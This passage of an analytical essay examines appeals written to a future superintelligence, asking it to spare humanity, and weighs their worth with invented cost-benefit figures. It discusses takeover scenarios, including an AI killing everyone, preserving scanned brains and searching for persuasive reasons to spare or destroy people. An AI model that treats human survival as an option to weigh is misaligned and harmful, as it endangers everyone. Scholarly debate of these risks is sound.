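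The mature superintelligence that would derive the argument itself gains a thousandth as much from reading it as the Young AI with a deadline. The one that would never raise the question gains slightly more than that Young AI, because it loses just as much by acting without the argument and can check it with less effort. Its speed doesn't help it find the argument if it never starts on the question. It is unclear how likely a superintelligence is to never raise the question, and the table doesn't settle this, but the chance may be small for an argument as familiar as this one.

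The table also assumes that the AI cares about what it will be able to do in the distant future. An AI whose only goal is to finish one task by tomorrow has no use for options after that. For such an AI, B is no higher than U, so a Young AI would lose the 1 unit it spent on reading. Neither a better-written argument nor more time to think would change this.

Even if the argument works, it may not keep humans alive. An AI that wants only to keep its options open could store the information it needs to recreate them later, which Turchin estimates would fit in a few milligrams of advanced computing material. He asks an AI that is determined to kill everyone to freeze or scan their brains first, and the 2023 appeal asks such an AI to make sure it can bring people back. Slepnev thought that arguments from humans' usefulness to an AI's research would save at most a handful of people as laboratory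 rats. The appeal's point about the cost of recreating people partly answers the storage objection, but that cost depends on future technology, which the AI will know more about than the people writing to it. The appeal adds that revived humans would be less inclined to trust the AI.

### Asking the reader to find better reasons

The 2023 appeal ends with a prompt for the AI to give the "best and most persuasive to me" reasons to help humanity. Turchin makes a similar request. He kept thinking of new reasons while writing, and supposes that a better thinker with more time would find many more.

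The letter writers concede in their request that the AI argues better than they do, so its ability to produce better arguments is no objection to the request. They are trying to direct its attention. Reading the request takes almost no effort, but complying with it means carrying out the whole search.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the search has a 5 per cent chance of finding a reason worth 10 units, so it is worth 0.5 on average. If searching would use up 4 units of a Young AI's resources, it should decline. A mature superintelligence that would use up only 0.01 should comply, and it gains 0.49 if it wouldn't have searched otherwise. An argument written out in full is most useful to a reader that can't derive it in time, while a bare request is most useful to one that can search easily but hasn't thought of doing so.

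The request asks only for reasons to spare humanity, so an AI that complied would be acting as humanity's advocate and would have to discount what it found. A careful AI would look for reasons on both sides, and a better search might also produce better reasons for destroying humanity. The request also asks for persuasive reasons, which may not be sound. The appeal calls the exercise "adversarial machine learning", the field that produced the attacks on KataGo. An AI that searched hard enough for whatever would persuade it might find a weakness in its own judgement instead of a good argument.

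Chakrabarti changed the prompt to ask for reasons that would persuade "a representative human". This makes the AI less likely to talk itself into a mistake, but gives it less reason to act on the answer. For example, a paperclip maximiser would not find it decisive that people love their children, though a typical person might. Chakrabarti also asks the AI to consult many reflective humans before it acts. It could learn things from those conversations that it can't learn by thinking, such as what people would offer in return for their lives.

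Nelson left even more of the work to his reader. He said that if a friendly AI existed in 2050, he would ask it which promise he should have made in 2007 to deter a hostile one, and would then act as if he had made that promise. A hostile AI would have to work out the promise for itself. Turchin thought it might doubt that Nelson would ever be in a position to ask.
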